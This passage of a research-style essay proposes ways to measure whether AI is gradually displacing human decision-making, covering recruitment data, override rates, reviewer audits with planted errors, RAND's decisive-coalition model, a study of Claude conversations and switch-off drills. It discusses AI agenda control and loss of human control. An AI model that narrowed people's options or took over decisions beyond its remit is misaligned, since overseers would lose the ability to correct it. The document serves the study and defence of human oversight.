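Researchers can track which tasks people still do better than AI, or as well at lower cost, by choosing a list of tasks in advance and retesting people and AI on all of them as new systems appear. If the list instead followed the work people still do, people might appear to be improving because they had moved to harder tasks. The average steam locomotive similarly became more powerful while steam was losing the lighter work.

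Imas and colleagues cite several tests that suggest humans recently kept an advantage over AI in long, many-step work. Leading AI models matched or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71 percent of well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. In banking, consulting, law and medicine, models succeeded on 67 percent of tasks that needed a single answer but only 24 percent of those that needed many steps. In research engineering, AI scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high on projects lasting 32 to 48 hours. Many of these results date from 2025, so the human advantage in long projects has probably shrunk since.

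A small refuge may last a long time, as nest boxes with small entrances did for great tits in Ram On. But a refuge for human workers can also fail before AI gets any better at the tasks within it. Suppose a hospital gives routine scans to AI and keeps difficult ones for its radiologists. Those radiologists learned to read difficult scans by first reading thousands of routine ones, but their successors will not have had that practice.

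Recruitment can reveal displacement years before total employment does. A profession of 100,000 people with 40-year careers needs 2,500 recruits a year to maintain its size. If recruitment halves, the profession shrinks by only 1,250 people a year and still has 87,500 members after a decade.

Plants show the same delay. Downey and Richardson describe American woods where there was consistently less than one native tree seedling per two square metres once an invasive honeysuckle covered more than about 15 percent of the ground. Mature trees can stand for decades with few seedlings growing beneath them.

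The 19 percent employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI is the most current sign of falling recruitment. Imas and colleagues also cite a 4.2 percent fall in starting wages. Because other things can also reduce hiring, a stronger test would compare new entrants with departures in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firms. It should also count the decisions new entrants make, because a bank could keep hiring junior underwriters who never underwrite a loan.

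Low recruitment can make a loss look larger than it is if former members can return. Downey and Richardson mention an orchid, *Epipactis albensis*, that can survive underground for 11 years. Recently retired professionals are a similar reserve for as long as they keep their skills.

### Overrides and time for review

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks AI has authority over (*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND interview, 2026).

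Override rates are hard to interpret alone. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases and reviewers catch half of them, overriding 1 percent of its decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 0.5 percent and reviewers still catch half the mistakes, the override rate falls to 0.25 percent. It falls by the same amount if the system does not improve and reviewers start catching only one mistake in eight.

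An organisation can tell careful review from careless review by planting cases that contain known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. For example, careful reviewers might catch about 100 of 200 planted errors, and careless ones about 25.

Review time is easier to record. An organisation can divide the hours its reviewers work by the number of decisions they review, then compare this average with the time a person needs to read a case properly. On the New York Stock Exchange, for example, the one-second standard left specialists no time for their usual auctions. A shorter average is less worrying if the remaining cases are simpler, so the comparison should use cases of similar difficulty.

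Neither measurement would detect what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which AI chooses which options people see. A hiring manager who freely chooses among five candidates has no reason to override the system that rejected the other 300. To test for this, the company could have a person draw up a separate shortlist from all the applications and check how often someone the AI had rejected would have got the job.

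### RAND's model of who can decide

Boudreaux and the mathematician Moon use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves. If a decisive coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), an earlier paper on combining beliefs, calls that member a dictator.

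Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose a five-person lending committee decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as the bank replaces some members with AI systems.

| Members of the minimal coalition | Five people | Three people and two AI systems | Two people and three AI systems |
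|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| People and AI | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Only AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest coalitions that can make a decision always have three members, and only their mix of people and AI systems changes. With two AI systems on the committee, people can act without AI only if all three of them agree. With three AI systems, people can never act without AI.

If the three AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they settle every vote. Two people still attend and vote, and the rules still allow mixed coalitions to win, but the people's votes never change the outcome. This matches the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

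They recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as those of governments and armed forces. In the example, the bank could require at least two human votes for any decision. Only three of the ten minimal coalitions would remain, and both people would belong to each. Either person could block any decision, but the two would still need an AI system's vote to make one.

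The metrics depend on whom the analyst counts as a participant. If five people vote on applications that an AI system has already filtered, the committee still has ten all-human coalitions, so the analyst has to treat the filter as part of the decision. A person who approves everything the AI recommends also counts as a full voter, so the metrics are most useful alongside tests with planted errors. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

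### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* provides a rare large-scale measurement, though of individuals rather than institutions. Two of its four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision or action that depended on personal values.

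Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two severe risks were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

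The risk that users hand over decisions or actions to AI is the closest to the displacement of human decision-makers. In the moderate and severe cases, the AI most often wrote complete messages or plans that users appeared to adopt unchanged, and users seldom objected. In 0.018 percent of all conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users said they regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

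The team analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase. But the increase may reflect a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

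Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, but gave lower ratings when the conversation showed they had acted against their values. Satisfaction is therefore a poor early warning, because people may enjoy handing over a decision and regret it only later.

The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it usually cannot show what users did afterwards. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Consumer chats also don't include the automated systems that banks, employers and governments use, so a low rate among consumers is weak evidence of who makes decisions in those organisations.

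### Spending on AI and the rise of AI-run firms

Imas and colleagues want researchers to track what firms spend on AI compared with their payroll, and to count running copies of AI as part of a firm's size. A company with 50 employees and 5,000 AI agents looks small in today's employment data.

Spending on new capacity can reveal a displacement early, as tractor purchases did, but AI's price can change much faster than a tractor's. If the price per task falls by 90% and a firm gives AI five times as many tasks, its AI spending halves. Researchers should therefore record the number of tasks or the amount of computing as well as spending. The evidence so far comes mostly from startups, where Carta's data suggest that money once spent on wages now goes to AI companies. This evidence does not show whether decisions have also moved to AI, since a firm can spend heavily on AI that only drafts documents.

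The market share of firms run almost entirely by AI may give no warning of displacement. In the earlier example by Imas and colleagues in which all the specialists lose their jobs at once, AI-only firms have displaced nobody when the best of them produces about 11 percent less per member than the human firms. A modest improvement in coordination then lets the AI-only firms take over completely.

The gap in cost or productivity is a better early sign. By Pirrong's estimates, London's cost advantage in German bond futures almost disappeared between October and November 1997, shortly before its market share collapsed. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI by giving human firms, mixed firms and AI-only firms identical contracts and recording the full cost of acceptable work, including correcting mistakes. A cost advantage may not lead to displacement if laws or customers' preferences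 protect human firms.

Experiments cited by Imas and colleagues suggest that AI-only firms were still unreliable in 2025. Shops run by AI performed worse over long periods unless people gave the AI substantial supporting software and procedures. This evidence comes from a few trials and doesn't cover whole markets. Imas and colleagues propose tracking the mix of human, mixed and AI-only firms in each market, and following individual workers between employers. The worker data could show whether someone lost a job because their firm reorganised or because a rival took its customers.

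### How output scales with the number of AI copies

Most benchmarks test how well a single AI system does a task. Imas and colleagues propose also measuring how output changes as more identical copies work together, with the same computing power for each copy. Researchers could give teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies a large project and plot output against team size on logarithmic scales. The slope shows how well the copies coordinate. A slope of 1 means ten times as many copies produce ten times as much.

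With current slopes of 0.48 to 0.68, a tenfold increase in copies raises output only three- to fivefold. In one set of tests, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs by leading AI systems to coordination between agents.

The measurement is meant to catch changes that ordinary benchmarks miss. Imas and colleagues warn that an improvement in coordination too small to register on any benchmark could reorganise an economy near a tipping point. Large gains in capability could cause little reorganisation in an economy far from one.

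A small improvement in coordination among AI copies could cause sudden job loss. In one example, coordination rises from 0.80 to 0.85, so a tenfold increase in a large team of copies multiplies output by about 7.1 instead of 6.3. That is enough to reduce specialist employment from twelve to zero, even though each copy is no better at coding or writing.

The result would depend on the project and on the software that organises the team. AI copies can search separate parts of a database more easily than they can write one coherent report. A single slope for "AI coordination" could therefore hide markets that are already close to tipping. A slope below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either, since human firms fail at about 0.85 in the example.

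### Slower recovery near a threshold

Some systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach a threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. Suppose a small disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(λt), where λ is negative and t is time. The closer λ is to zero, the slower the recovery. If random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing the system, the formulas in *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) are

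autocorrelation = exp(λτ)

variance = −σ²/(2λ)

If λ changes from −0.5 to −0.1 per day, a disturbance takes 7 days to shrink by half instead of 1.4, and the variance becomes five times as large. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely the system's state resembles its state a time τ earlier, rises from 0.61 to 0.90 when τ is one day.

In the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, incumbents can keep challengers out by being numerous, and challengers die out more slowly as that protection weakens. A few challengers that arrive among many incumbents decline at the rate q(b − 1), where q is the challengers' growth rate without competition and b measures how strongly incumbents suppress that growth. If b falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the challengers decline at a quarter of the earlier rate. Once b is below 1, their numbers grow.

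In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Veraart and colleagues, a population of cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from small dilutions as increasing light brought it closer to collapse, an effect called critical slowing down. The researchers caused the disturbances themselves, which made the recovery easier to measure than it is in most natural systems.

Boulton and colleagues looked for the same pattern as electric cars began to replace petrol and diesel cars, using the daily share of advert views on Auto Trader that went to electric cars from 2018 to July 2023. The share jumped on five occasions, after government announcements, a fuel shortage and rises in fuel prices. The time it took to fall most of the way back grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. Autocorrelation and variance also rose, and views of cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 appeared to pass a tipping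 point in December 2022.

Some of this has other explanations. The two early jumps followed announcements about banning new petrol cars, while the three later ones followed problems with fuel. Interest may have taken longer to fade after the later jumps because fuel stayed expensive. Variance can also rise simply because a share grows. If shocks change the odds by the same percentage, the variance is about 15 times larger at a 4 percent share than at 1 percent. A growing share would not explain the longer recovery times, however.

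Later growth fits the forecast but does not confirm it. In Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026), a dealer reports that the used electric car market grew 32 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after growing 45 percent over the previous 12 months, and says higher fuel prices contributed. Dealers were still describing the market as at a tipping point more than three years after the apparent change in advert views.

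### False alarms from beehives

Early warning signals can work poorly in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature records from ten honeybee hives in Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

The researchers scored how well each signal separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A simple fall in average temperature scored higher in both cases, at 0.57 with daily temperatures and 0.66 with the 20-minute readings.

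Even that signal was not useful as an alarm. With the threshold that best fitted the daily data, it missed two of the five hives that collapsed and went off in all five that survived. Ten hives are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, but simulations also suggested that such signals need years of data. In a simulated colony, they became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurements.

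*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and autocorrelation can both rise without any tipping point, for example when random shocks become more persistent. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in complex systems these warning signals may appear only very close to a tipping point.

Better statistics may reduce false alarms. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes a method for distinguishing the accelerating rise in variance expected near a threshold from an ordinary upward trend. The method performed well in simulations, but these leave out some complications of real data.

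### Why a smooth displacement would go unnoticed

Critical slowing down occurs only when a stable state is losing stability. In a smooth displacement, the challenger already has an advantage, so the incumbent's position is no longer stable and there is no threshold ahead. Proverbio and colleagues likewise note that theory does not predict these signals for such gradual changes.

In the logistic equation, when the challenger's advantage s is constant, the logarithm of its odds follows a straight line over time. A shock that raises the odds by 10 percent leaves them 10 percent above their old path at every later date. Because the system never returns to that path, its recovery cannot slow down. Monitoring for critical slowing down would therefore miss a steady transfer of decisions to AI, while the growth rate of AI's odds would show it from the start.

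Measuring how long people take to return to old habits could still give warning where their position is stable for now. Suppose a free trial leads a law firm's staff to use AI for more decisions. If they return to their old habits within a week after one trial but take two months after a later one, their role in those decisions may be becoming less stable. The firm would need daily records and several similar trials, and it would have to check that the AI had not become more useful between them.

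### Switching the system off

The most direct test of whether people could take a task back is to have them do it with the AI switched off. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An organisation could run unannounced drills on past or low-risk cases and record how accurately people decide and how many cases they complete. The drills should include staff who joined after the AI arrived, because the average for all staff could hide a lack of skill among newcomers.

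How much work people can do without an AI system matters as much as how accurately they do it. During the flash crash, some trading firms went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few securities. Similarly, if an AI system reads 1,000 scans a day and a hospital's doctors can read only 100, the hospital cannot do without the system, even if the doctors read every scan correctly. The closure of the New York Stock Exchange floor in 2020 tested the reverse, whether trading could continue on computers without the people on the floor.

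People can do poorly on a measurement without having lost something important. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to understand the world, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. A hospital might also be able to switch to another company's AI, though this would not help if both systems made the same mistakes.

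A good drill result does not guarantee that people could take back control. Even if a hospital's doctors can still diagnose patients without AI, that is not enough if nobody there has the authority to stop using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things that can keep delegation reversible: effective rights to decide, alternatives to the current system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A full drill would also test whether managers could legally end the contract, recover their data and keep the organisation running during the change.
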